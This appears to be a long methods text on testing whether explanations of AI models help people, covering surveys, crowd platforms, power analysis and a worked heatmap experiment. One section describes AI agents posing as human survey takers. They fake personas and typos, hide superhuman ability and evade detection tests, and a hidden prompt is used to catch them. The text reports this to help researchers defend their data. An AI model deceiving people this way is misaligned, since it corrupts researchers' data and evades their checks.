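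The groups' ratings of satisfaction with the AI agent, which covered statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", were equivalent to within half a point (p = 0.048). The survey therefore did not show a difference that had appeared in the test. In the same team's earlier chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues also found that real explanations raised scores but made no significant difference to survey ratings.

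The result was less clear when people rated statements about whether the explanations had helped them understand. The informative group's ratings were about 0.3 standard deviations higher, but the experiment established neither a difference (p = 0.091) nor equivalence (p = 0.416). Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 175 people per group, and each group had 63. Asking people whether an explanation helped may work better than asking whether they liked it, but it would need far more participants than the performance test did.

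Some ratings correlated with performance. People who made smaller errors felt better prepared by the practice round (r = −0.39 between error and rating) and rated the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32). But the website had shown them their errors and bonuses during the test, before the survey, so their ratings may reflect how well they knew they had done. Even if they hadn't seen their results, ratings that correlate with performance may not show which explanation is best, because someone who is good with money will do well and feel well prepared whichever explanation they read.

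### Automatic scores against ratings

Many developers use an even easier substitute, a score computed without asking anybody. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) checked such scores against people's ratings, using HotpotQA, a public ranking of models that answer questions and pick out the sentences that support each answer. The main score measures how closely a model's answers and chosen sentences match those of human annotators.

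Seventy-five Mechanical Turk workers each rated 25 answers from one of 15 systems, of which ten were real and five artificial. The team measured how well scores and ratings agreed with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

Most of the correlations were below a τ of 0.5, the level at which two rankings agree on three pairs out of four. One artificial system reproduced the annotators' own answers and sentences, so it ranked first on the automatic scores, but it ranked in the middle for usability. The time workers took was only weakly related to the scores and the ratings.

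The main score's correlation with the ratings also fell from moderate to around zero or below as newer systems entered the ranking. Schuff and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Their explanation is plausible, but ten real systems spread over several years are too few to establish a trend.

The study compared automatic scores with human ratings, so it shows that the scores are a poor guide to what people like, but it did not test whether they predict what people can do. Colin and colleagues tested this for heatmaps and found only a weak relation between the Deletion score and usefulness.

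### A scale for perceived predictability

Ratings may be disappointing partly because the questions are bad. Many teams write a single question of their own, and it is unclear exactly what it measures. In 2026, Schuff and colleagues more carefully developed a scale for how predictable a system seems to its users. They started with 60 statements and cut them to 40 after comments from six experts, then to 12 after 25 crowdworkers explained in their own words what the statements meant to them. After another 200 people used those 12, the team kept six, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Users rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the score is the average.

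The six answers agree closely with one another. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's α, which for k questions with an average correlation of r is approximately

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With six questions and an average correlation of 0.804, α is 0.96 out of a possible 1. But six questions that all measured the wrong thing could also correlate this closely, so the team needed evidence that the scale responds to predictability. They showed each of the 200 people one of five versions of an imaginary program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Some versions came with fewer examples or contradicted themselves. The version people saw accounted for 25% of the variation in scores, and the scale distinguished six of the ten pairs of versions.

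The scale did less well with a real classifier, which labelled restaurant reviews by adding up a score for each word. Another 200 people studied 20 of its decisions, predicted new ones and then filled in the scale. When the team added random noise to the classifier, people's predictions got worse, but they rated it no less predictable. They also rated it more predictable when they saw heatmaps instead of bar charts of the same information, though the heatmaps didn't improve their predictions. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people have their own opinion of whether a review is positive and mistake it for knowledge of the classifier, which can't happen with meaningless shapes.

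The abstract reports that the scale nevertheless predicts how well people do, which holds in a statistical model that also accounts for trust, time and several other factors (p = 0.01). In the same model, people who trusted the classifier more predicted it worse. The plain correlation between the scale and correct predictions was only 0.05 (p = 0.48), so a company that had only the questionnaire would have learned almost nothing about which of its users could predict the system.

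### Why collect them at all

Some claims are about feelings. If a bank says that refused applicants find its letters clear, asking them tests the claim directly. Feelings also affect what people do. Schuff and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that people won't use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them.

Perceived and actual understanding are most informative when measured together. To argue for the new scale, Schuff and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt that they had learned less. Exam results alone would not have shown why students might resist active classes. Stumpf and colleagues also recommend measuring both kinds of understanding, because users who overestimate their understanding may rely on a system too much, while those who underestimate it may not use the system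 enough.

Logs also cover people at their real work over months, including doctors and fraud reviewers who would never find time for an experiment. Buçinca and colleagues distrust proxy tasks and ratings, but they concede that realistic experiments are expensive and may slow the field down. They want researchers to develop cheap methods that correctly predict what happens in real use.

### Checking a signal against performance

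A team can find out whether it has such a method by measuring the signal and performance together on a subsample. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) shows that this adds little work for participants. For each recommendation, the software logged how long the explanation was on screen. Participants then said whether they would accept the recommendation, answered two comprehension questions and gave three ratings. The explanation had disappeared by the time participants answered the comprehension questions, so these also tested memory, but they had right answers that the team could use to check the other measures.

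Suppose that a charity has thousands of volunteers who check a model's bird labels online, and wants to use their speed to choose between heatmap designs. It first picks several hundred volunteers at random and mixes photos with known labels into their ordinary work. It also randomly assigns each of them one of four displays. The results might be:

| Display | Seconds per photo | Correct on known photos |
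|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 9.0 | 70% |
| Placebo heatmap | 7.5 | 69% |
| Design A | 8.5 | 78% |
| Design B | 6.5 | 71% |

Speed and accuracy rank three of the six pairs of displays in the same order and the other three in opposite orders, so τ is zero. If the charity had gone by speed, it would have chosen design B and ranked the placebo above design A. It should therefore stop using speed as a signal of usefulness. Even if its fastest volunteers are also its most accurate, that would show only that skilled birdwatchers work faster.

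The charity has to compare displays with each other, and it should use several, because with only two a worthless signal would pick the right one half the time. It should also decide how much agreement it will require before it looks at the data, and run the check on the task in which it will use the signal, since the trust ratings in Buçinca and colleagues' study reversed when the task changed.

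Passing the check shows only that a signal works for the users and designs tested. Schuff and colleagues advise repeating such checks periodically, because designers who know that speed counts will start to design for it. The charity could permanently keep a few known photos in the stream and return to full performance tests if the faster displays are no longer the more accurate ones.

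## Recruiting participants and the limits of crowd platforms

An experiment can refute a claim only about people like its participants. Most researchers recruit students or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, because the professionals who would use an explanation are scarce and expensive. Crowd workers' responses have also become harder to trust, since a worker can now use an AI to do the task.

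### Which claims each group can refute

A study of crowd workers can neither support nor refute a developer's claim that heatmaps help radiologists spot a model's mistakes on chest scans. If 300 crowd workers do no better with the heatmaps than without them, the heatmaps may still help radiologists, because someone who has read 10,000 scans may learn a lot from a bright patch beside the heart that would mean nothing to a crowd worker. If the crowd workers do better, the heatmaps might only have shown them where the lungs are, which radiologists already know.

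Experiments with crowd workers can refute claims about the general public, such as a bank's claim that refused applicants can tell from its letter what they would have to change. They can also test a step in an expert's task that needs no expertise. If hardly any crowd workers can distinguish the two shades of red that a heatmap uses, radiologists probably can't either.

Students who have taken a course in machine learning are reasonable stand-ins for junior engineers, but not for doctors or pilots. A lecturer's own students may also guess which result the lecturer wants.

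A claim about how an explanation affects professionals has to be tested with professionals, and a handful of them is rarely enough to refute it. If an explanation raised radiologists' accuracy from 70% to 75%, three radiologists with 20 scans each would get about three more answers right out of 60, but their total would typically vary by more than that by chance. Suh and colleagues found studies with only two or three experts, and they point out that it is hard to find experts who aren't already working on the tool. Experts who are working on it may be poor judges of it. Suh and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts were vastly overconfident about their understanding of methods they had helped to design.

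### How a crowd study runs

The two best-known platforms have been Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which caters to academic researchers. A researcher posts a task and a price, and workers who meet the researcher's conditions do it unsupervised on their own computers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) tested how well the usual safeguards work. In July and August 2025, 250 workers took the study's survey about drones and privacy while software recorded what they typed, copied and pasted.

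The first safeguard is screening. Xu and Malkin admitted only US workers with an approval rate above 98% on earlier tasks. They suspected a worker of using a chatbot if the worker admitted it, copied a passage of the survey and pasted in outside text, or pasted something for every open question. On the basic survey, this rule flagged 8% of workers on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Requiring a high approval rate evidently does little to keep out chatbot users, perhaps because researchers who can't recognize a chatbot's answers approve them too. Accounts can also change owners. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker numbers.

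Comprehension checks are questions about the instructions. Three leading chatbots passed the check in the drone survey, but only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users did, compared with 90.9% of other workers. Xu and Malkin think some people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. The check therefore caught some bad data but missed about two-thirds of the suspected chatbot users.

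Attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "disagree", are meant to catch people who aren't reading, so an AI that reads every question can pass them. Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes surveys by itself, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, PNAS).

Fair pay may encourage participants to work carefully, but it also attracts people who want the money without doing the work. Xu and Malkin paid everyone $15 an hour, including those they suspected of cheating. This protects honest workers from losing pay over a false accusation, but people who cheat get paid too.

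Ethics review is mainly meant to protect participants, so it doesn't protect the data either, and it can make checking for cheating harder. Xu and Malkin's consent form said they would record typing and clicks, which may have warned some cheats. Stronger measures, such as screen recording, raise privacy concerns.

### From chatbots to agents

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first careful estimate of chatbot use among crowd workers. In June 2023 they paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts for $1 each. They trained a classifier on summaries written before ChatGPT existed and on new ones generated by ChatGPT, then applied it to the workers' 46 summaries. It labelled 33% to 46% of them as synthetic, depending on the threshold. At the stricter threshold, it flagged none of the five summaries that workers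 had typed without pasting anything.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran a follow-up on Prolific a month later and estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a chatbot (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). Because summarizing is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, these figures probably overstate the problem for other tasks. Experiments on explanations that predate ChatGPT, such as those by Dinu and colleagues (2020) and Colin and colleagues (2021), avoid this problem, but careless workers could still have affected their results.

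An AI agent can read a study's pages, click and type without supervision, whereas a person who pastes answers from a chatbot still has to sit through the study. Westwood's agent ran on o4-mini, which newer models have since surpassed. It kept its age, income and education consistent, made typing mistakes that fit this persona, and declined 97.7% of tasks that would have revealed superhuman ability, such as reciting the US Constitution. When Westwood gave it a well-known political science experiment with two versions, it correctly guessed the study's purpose in 84.7% of trials for one version and 96.3% for the other.

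In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured how many workers seem to use AI agents to answer surveys. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, because failing a test is weak evidence of AI use if people often fail it too. Some tests had failure rates above 16%. The team kept the five tests that people rarely failed but commercial agents often did. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of the five, compared with 6% of workers on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk, with five other platforms in between.

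The estimates vary partly because researchers looked for different things:

| Source | Looked for | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | Chatbot-written summaries | 33–46% | – |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | Chatbot-written summaries | – | 33–35% (Prolific) |
| Xu and Malkin | Pasted text or an admission | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | AI agents | 41% | 6–20% (six platforms) |
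| Prolific's own study | Text that no human wrote | 16% | Under 1% (12 companies) |

The last row comes from Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, which reports on a study that Prolific funded. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, thinks poor work by humans is a bigger problem than AI agents. He also thinks the flagged Mechanical Turk answers came from crude old scripts, because they were much worse than a chatbot's. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders test its detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), including Gordon, argue that Westwood overstates the danger. The rate Zhang and colleagues found for Prolific is not far above the rate for people tested in person, which gives Gordon's side some independent support.

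All the studies that compared platforms found by far the worst results on Mechanical Turk. The platform closed permanently on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). Anyone repeating the many explanation experiments that ran there will have to recruit elsewhere, from workers who may differ in skill and honesty.

### Which interpretability tasks are most exposed

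Written answers are the most exposed to crowd workers using chatbots, as when Colin and colleagues asked people to describe a feature in a few words. Tasks that require reading come next, such as finding the odd passage out or predicting how a classifier will label a film review. The worst case may be a study that asks people to predict a chatbot's answer, as Hong and Roth's did with student volunteers, because a crowd worker could put the question to the same chatbot.

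Choosing between two photos takes a few seconds, less time than consulting a chatbot, so workers have little reason to cheat by using one. However, an agent that can see images can still complete the task.

AI answers can distort a comparison in either direction. If a share c of participants in each group uses an AI that does equally well with or without the explanation, then

measured gain = (1 − c) × true gain

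With c = 0.3, a true gain of 8 percentage points appears as only 5.6, and a team may wrongly conclude that the explanation failed. But an agent that guesses the hypothesis may produce the result the team hoped for, especially when the survey asks whether the explanation was helpful. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, Mechanical Turk workers rated AI use in surveys as far more ethical than the in-person group did. The difference was no longer significant after Zhang and colleagues removed everyone who had failed a detection test.

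### Defences that researchers have tested

The simplest defence is to ask people not to use AI. In a second study on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 workers to nine combinations of requests and obstacles. Estimated chatbot use was 27.6% with no request or obstacle, 24.0% with a direct request, and 15.9% when the team also showed the abstract as an image, which workers couldn't copy. But people who apparently wrote their own summaries after a direct request included fewer of the essential keywords.

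Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of Mechanical Turk workers still used a chatbot when copy and paste was blocked, and 29.4% gave worthless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Asking workers whom they would like to have dinner with helped reveal chatbot use. Of the 46 suspected chatbot users, 16 named a scientist, compared with 1 of the 153 others.

Commercial agents sometimes reveal that they aren't human. In Xu and Malkin's tests in February 2026, Google's Gemini agent refused the survey every time because the consent form required human answers. Perplexity's agent identified itself as an AI in 27 of the 28 surveys it completed. Researchers can't rely on agents built to deceive them to disclose this.

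Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each. No single check caught them all. An instruction hidden from human participants caught all five agents that ran on an open-source browser tool. Logging paste events caught two of the other four, and reCAPTCHA, Google's bot detector, caught the remaining two. Together, these three checks would have caught all 360 runs, but it is easy to pick such a combination after seeing the results, and new agents may avoid it.

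Written answers also distinguished the agents from 3,242 human participants better than timing or ratings did. But general detectors of AI text may miss the difference. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that such detectors easily spot naive AI use but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a particular person. Combining several behavioural clues worked better.

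Cost is another barrier to cheating, but it is weakening. An expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that the tests never detected. Each survey paid $1, but the agent cost $6.23 to run and took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 minutes for people. Three of Rilla and colleagues' agents ran on a desktop computer and cost only electricity, but the hidden instruction exposed them every time. So neither study produced an agent that was both cheap and undetected. Agents are harder to detect when a person helps them past the difficult parts. One commercial agent with this help went undetected by Zhang and colleagues' tests in a third of its runs, although a flaw in the survey may have made this easier.

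For an explanation experiment, I would use several checks and place them before participants see any explanation. If the checks come afterwards, the explanation can affect who fails them. For example, a long written explanation might lead more people to paste text into a chatbot, and excluding those people would mean the two groups were no longer comparable.

The strongest defence against LLM-generated answers is to watch participants work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) suggests live video sessions in which participants answer aloud, but warns that these take far more staff time.

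### A thousand neuron descriptions for $720

Crowd workers can very cheaply answer questions that require human judgment but not human learning. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods that write descriptions of neurons in image models. It used 100 neurons from each of two models, for a total of 1,000 neuron-description pairs.

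Earlier crowd studies had shown workers the images that activate a neuron most and asked whether the description fitted. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to know whether it fits across all images. Take a neuron with the description "lizard". For each image i, let aᵢ be the neuron's activity, and let cᵢ be 1 if the image contains a lizard and 0 if it doesn't, with both then rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The description's score is the correlation

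ρ = (1/N) × Σ aᵢcᵢ

where N is the number of images, here 50,000. A computer can calculate every aᵢ, but people have to look for the lizards. At $0.004 per judgment and three workers per image, that would cost $600 for a single pair.

The obvious saving is to check a random sample. But if only 50 of the 50,000 images contain a lizard, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none. Oikarinen and colleagues used importance sampling instead, which works as follows:

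1. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, makes a rough guess ĉᵢ at whether each image contains a lizard.
2. The computer draws images with a probability qᵢ roughly proportional to |aᵢĉᵢ|, plus a small constant so that every image has some chance. It therefore favors images that activate the neuron strongly and seem to contain a lizard.
3. Workers mark which of the drawn images really contain one.
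4. To correct for the uneven draw, the computer divides each image's contribution by Nqᵢ. An image that was ten times as likely to come up as in a random draw counts one-tenth as much.

In tests on neurons with known answers, this needed about 30 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy.

The other problem is that workers make mistakes. In a trial with nine workers per image, 13% of judgments were wrong. With a rare object such as a lizard, false sightings would far outnumber real ones. The team therefore combined the judgments with Bayes' rule. If p is the probability of a lizard before anyone looks, and two workers both report one, the probability becomes

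0.87² × p / (0.87² × p + 0.13² × (1 − p))

This is 98% for p = 0.5 but only 31% for p = 0.01, whereas a simple average or majority vote would treat the lizard as certain either way. If the two workers disagree, their judgments cancel out and the probability stays at p. Using SigLIP's guess as p cut the number of judgments needed by about another factor of five.

The two savings multiply to about 150, which reduced the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. Each pair needed 90 images and two workers per image, or 180 judgments at $0.004, which comes to $0.72. The average correlations were:

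| Description method | ResNet-50, equal p | ResNet-50, p from SigLIP | ViT-B/16, equal p | ViT-B/16, p from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, but this version of the method also learns its descriptions from SigLIP's labels. The columns with p = 0.01 for every image are therefore the fairer test, because SigLIP's predictions don't affect the combined judgments. In those columns, the method's lead over the runner-up is only slightly more than one standard error on either model, though its lead over the weaker methods is more secure.

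Testing MAIA's 200 descriptions cost less than the roughly $181 that the team spent on generating them, but this low price leaves little pay for the workers. A worker would have to judge a page of 15 images in about 14 seconds to earn the $15 an hour that Xu and Malkin paid. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that lay workers may favor simple descriptions over ones that require expert knowledge.

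None of the workers used a description to predict or decide anything, so the study could refute the claim that "lizard" fits a neuron, but not the claim that knowing the description helps an engineer.

### Why the cost of a usefulness test grows so quickly

Suppose a team wants to compare five explanation methods on three sets of medical scans, with both lay people and radiologists. Each person sees only one kind of explanation and one set of scans. With 50 people per group, the design grows like this:

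| Design | Groups | People |
|---|---|---|
| One method against no explanation | 2 | 100 |
| Add a placebo | 3 | 150 |
| Test five methods instead of one | 7 | 350 |
| Use three sets of scans | 21 | 1,050 |
| Test lay people and radiologists | 42 | 2,100 |

If a session takes 20 minutes, the 1,050 lay people would cost $5,250 at $15 an hour, and the 1,050 radiologists would cost $52,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Finding that many radiologists would be harder than paying them, since Furby and colleagues tested only 12 doctors and trainees. Supervising every session one at a time would take 700 hours. Fifty people per group may also be too few. Detecting a difference in ratings as small as the one in Shymanski and colleagues' Social Security experiment would take about 175 per group, or 7,350 people in total. A power calculation would give the right number for the effect the team cares about.

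Importance sampling would not help much here. It reduces the number of images people have to judge, whereas this design is expensive because each group needs new people who haven't learned from another explanation.

The team could first test all five methods on 350 lay people, using one set of scans, and then test only the best method on radiologists. This is affordable, but it risks discarding the method that radiologists would have found most useful. If the claim is only about radiologists, it is better to skip the lay people, choose one method in advance, and have each radiologist judge many scans, with explanations shown for a random half.

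## Sample size, analysis and verdict in one worked study

An experiment with too few people often can't refute anything, because its results fit both a useful explanation and a useless one. Peters and Carman reviewed 220 user studies for *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* and found that 88.2% of the papers gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis, a calculation of how large an effect a team can expect to detect. Yet 150 of the 220 papers generalized well beyond the people tested.

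Baer and colleagues published their sample size calculation, data and preregistered plan, so readers can check each step. They asked whether people understand a model better when its explanations are more faithful, and measured understanding by forward simulation.

### Why the experiment had no real model

The team wanted to compare heatmaps that were 100%, 85%, 70% and 55% correct. With a real model, nobody knows exactly what a fully correct heatmap looks like. Researchers can estimate correctness by altering the input and watching the output, but the estimate depends on how they alter it. If people predicted badly, the cause could be the model, the heatmap or the estimate.

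So Baer and colleagues generated curves, fixed the class of each one themselves, and told participants that an AI had classified them. Each curve had 200 points and was the sum of two parts,

x = n + f

where n is a random walk, a line that wanders up and down by chance, and f is zero except along a stretch of 30 points. There it adds a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The random walk has peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people need the heatmap to see which one counts. With photos, they could have relied on their eyes and general knowledge instead.

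A fully correct heatmap highlights the 30 points that matter. It doesn't show whether they form a peak or a valley, and their position is unrelated to the class, so the heatmap alone can't reveal the class. To make a heatmap less correct, the team slid the highlighted region sideways. At 70% correctness, the region covers 21 of the points that matter and 9 neighbouring points.

This control makes the study less realistic. Errors in real heatmaps are messier than a sideways shift. The simulated AI was also always right, whereas a real model may rely on a spurious pattern. A faithful heatmap would then direct people to a pattern that the model uses but that doesn't hold in the world.

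The team recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, paid them £3 each and assigned them at random to one of the four levels. Everyone predicted the class of 20 practice curves and was shown the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted the class of 20 test curves without feedback.

### The sample-size calculation

To choose a sample size, a team has to guess how much people's scores will vary. Baer and colleagues assumed that scores would be spread evenly between 35% and 95%. The standard deviation of an even spread is its width divided by √12, so

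σ = 0.60 / √12 = 0.173

With 50 people per group, the standard error of the difference between two group averages, meaning the typical size of a difference due to chance alone, is

SE = σ × √(2/50) = 0.173 × 0.2 = 0.0346

A one-tailed test at the usual 5% level counts a drop as significant if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 5.7 percentage points. But if the true drop were exactly 5.7 points, half of all such experiments would miss it. To be detected 80% of the time, the true drop must be another 0.842 standard errors larger:

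(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.0346 = 0.086

The experiment therefore had 80% power to detect a drop of 8.6 points. A two-tailed test would need about 65 people per group, instead of 50, to detect the same drop. This estimate uses the rule n ≈ 16σ²/δ² per group, where δ is the effect to detect, from *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026).

The one-tailed test is reasonable because Baer and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect and preregistered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis. A team that chooses its tests after seeing the data can often find one that gives the answer it wanted.

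Preregistration works only if somebody compares the plan with the paper. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, cite studies from several fields showing that researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. They also cite a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) presents a more sceptical view, suggesting that open data, open code and checks of alternative analyses may deter the same abuses. Researchers can combine these measures with preregistration, and Baer and colleagues released their data, analysis scripts and the code that generates the curves.

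### Two tests and four verdicts

Guessing would score 0.5. The groups' results were:

| Heatmap correctness | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

For each comparison, the team ran two tests. The first, an ordinary test, checks whether the group with less correct heatmaps did worse. If it finds no significant drop, there may still be one. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that no experiment can prove that an effect is exactly zero. Researchers can, however, reject effects large enough to matter. The second test, a non-inferiority test, does this by checking whether the data rule out a drop of 10 points (two extra errors in 20 predictions) or more.

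If d is the lower group's average minus the higher group's, the two test statistics are

t₀ = d / SE and t_Δ = (d + 0.10) / SE

The ordinary test finds a drop if t₀ is below about −1.66. The non-inferiority test rules out a 10-point drop if t_Δ is above about 1.66. Together they allow four verdicts:

| Is there a significant drop? | Do the data rule out 10 points or more? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
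| Yes | No | Meaningful reduction |
| Yes | Yes | Small but detectable |
| No | Yes | No meaningful difference |
| No | No | Inconclusive |

Baer and colleagues had planned five comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to 1.7 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Meaningful reduction |
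| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to 3.2 | No meaningful difference |

The label "meaningful reduction" is too strong, because it requires only that there is some drop and that the drop might be 10 points or more. In the comparison of 85% with 70%, the true drop could be as small as 2 points. Only the comparison of 55% with 100% gives significant evidence of a drop larger than 10 points, and that result is barely significant (one-tailed p = 0.044).

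### Why 85% against 100% was inconclusive

Scores varied more than the team had assumed, especially with fully correct heatmaps. With the observed standard deviations, the standard error is

SE = √(0.237²/51 + 0.179²/51) = 0.0416

so the experiment had 80% power only for a drop of 2.487 × 0.0416, or about 10 points. The observed drop was 6.6. To detect a true drop of that size, the team would have needed

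n = 2.487² × (0.237² + 0.179²) / 0.066² ≈ 125

people per group. Showing that a drop of 6.6 points is smaller than 10 would be harder still, because only 3.4 points separate the two. It would take about 470 people per group. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, warns that researchers often overlook this when they plan such studies.

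Baer and colleagues had called their guess of 0.173 for the standard deviation conservative, but it was too low because people tended to either work out the rule or miss it. Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, which a guesser would manage about 0.6% of the time. Most of the others stayed near chance. If half a group guesses and the other half is right 95% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.24, almost exactly what the team observed. A figure like that is a better starting point for planning a test of a rule that people either get or miss.

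A team that can't predict the spread could also plan to analyze the data partway through and collect more if the result is unclear. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) describes such sequential designs. The team has to adjust its tests for the extra analyses, because stopping as soon as an unadjusted test is significant produces too many false positives.

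The two clusters also mean that hardly anyone scored near the average of 0.690. Less correct heatmaps seem mainly to have reduced the number of people who worked out the task. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 0.75.

### A null result at the floor

Baer and colleagues found no meaningful difference between 55% and 70% correctness, and suggest that correctness stops mattering below some threshold. But most people in the two lowest groups were probably guessing, which would also explain the result. If everyone tossed a coin for each of 20 curves, their scores would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.112. These two groups had averages close to 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.131 and 0.125.

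The 70% group scored only 4.4 points above chance. The 55% group could hardly have scored 10 points lower than the 70% group, however bad its heatmaps were, so the non-inferiority test was almost bound to rule out such a drop. An easier task, on which people with 70% correct heatmaps scored well above chance, would leave room for a 10-point drop, so the test could realistically fail.

The margin was also generous. Axelsson describes a common guideline from medicine that the margin should be at most half the benefit the standard treatment has reliably shown over a placebo. Here the standard treatment is a fully correct heatmap, which put people 19 points above chance, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at about 12 points. Half of that lower bound is about 6 points, and with that margin the verdict on 55% against 70% would have been borderline.

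Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for choosing a margin can set it at the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This margin reflects what the sample can show, but smaller losses can still matter. A developer who twice accepted a 10-point loss, each time comparing a new heatmap only with the previous one, would lose the entire benefit.

### Naming the rule and rating the explanation

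After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Only 14 of the 51 with fully correct heatmaps named the peaks and valleys. Of the 23 in that group who scored at least 0.8, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 reported no pattern. Some of those 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the classifier, or may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. Two people coded the answers separately and agreed on 173 of 200 before they discussed the rest, so vague wording probably also explains some of the mismatch between scores and descriptions.

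Participants also rated the explanations on five statements. Their ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully correct, but most of the correlations in the other groups were close to zero. In the 55% group, where people did little better than guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group.

Ratings may therefore be least informative when explanations are poor, which is when a developer most needs a warning. But this comes from an exploratory analysis of 20 correlations, each based on about 50 people. Even the largest correlation, 0.43, differs from a correlation of zero in another group by only about two standard errors.

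### What the result refutes

The experiment counts against the claim that a faithful heatmap is enough for people to understand a classifier. More than half of the people with perfect heatmaps scored below 0.8, and 37 of 51 couldn't name a simple rule. The experiment is still consistent with the claim that faithfulness matters, since accuracy clearly fell between 100% and 70% faithfulness.

The study also can't show whether the heatmaps helped, because every group saw them. Colin and colleagues included a group without heatmaps and a placebo group. Without such groups, we can't tell whether a 70% correct heatmap is slightly better than none, or worse because it draws attention to the wrong part of the curve.

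When an explanation fails to help, its inventor can usually blame something else. The people were careless, the display was confusing, or 20 practice trials weren't enough. Some of these excuses will be true, so a team should build in checks that can tell them apart:

| Possible cause of a null result | A check that narrows it down | What Baer and colleagues' experiment shows |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation contains no usable information | Have a program make the predictions from the explanation | No such check, but even at 55% the highlight covers the middle of the peak or valley |
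| People misread the display | Ask them what it means | 23 of 200 described only the highlighting and never the curve |
| Training was too short | Plot accuracy during practice | The 100% group was reliably above chance from the seventh trial, the others never |
| The sample was careless or unsuitable | Test comprehension first, then repeat with other people | Everyone passed a comprehension check, but nobody watched them work |
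| The task was too hard | Include an explanation that ought to work | 23 of 51 people with fully correct heatmaps did well |

The group with fully correct heatmaps is the most valuable of these checks. Its members had the same display, training and task as everyone else, and many of them succeeded, so those conditions cannot fully explain why the 70% group failed. Brain researchers reason similarly when they stimulate part of the brain and see no change in behaviour. *When and How to Interpret Null Results in NIBS*, a guide to such experiments, gives more weight to a null result if the researchers aimed the stimulation precisely or confirmed that it affected the brain.

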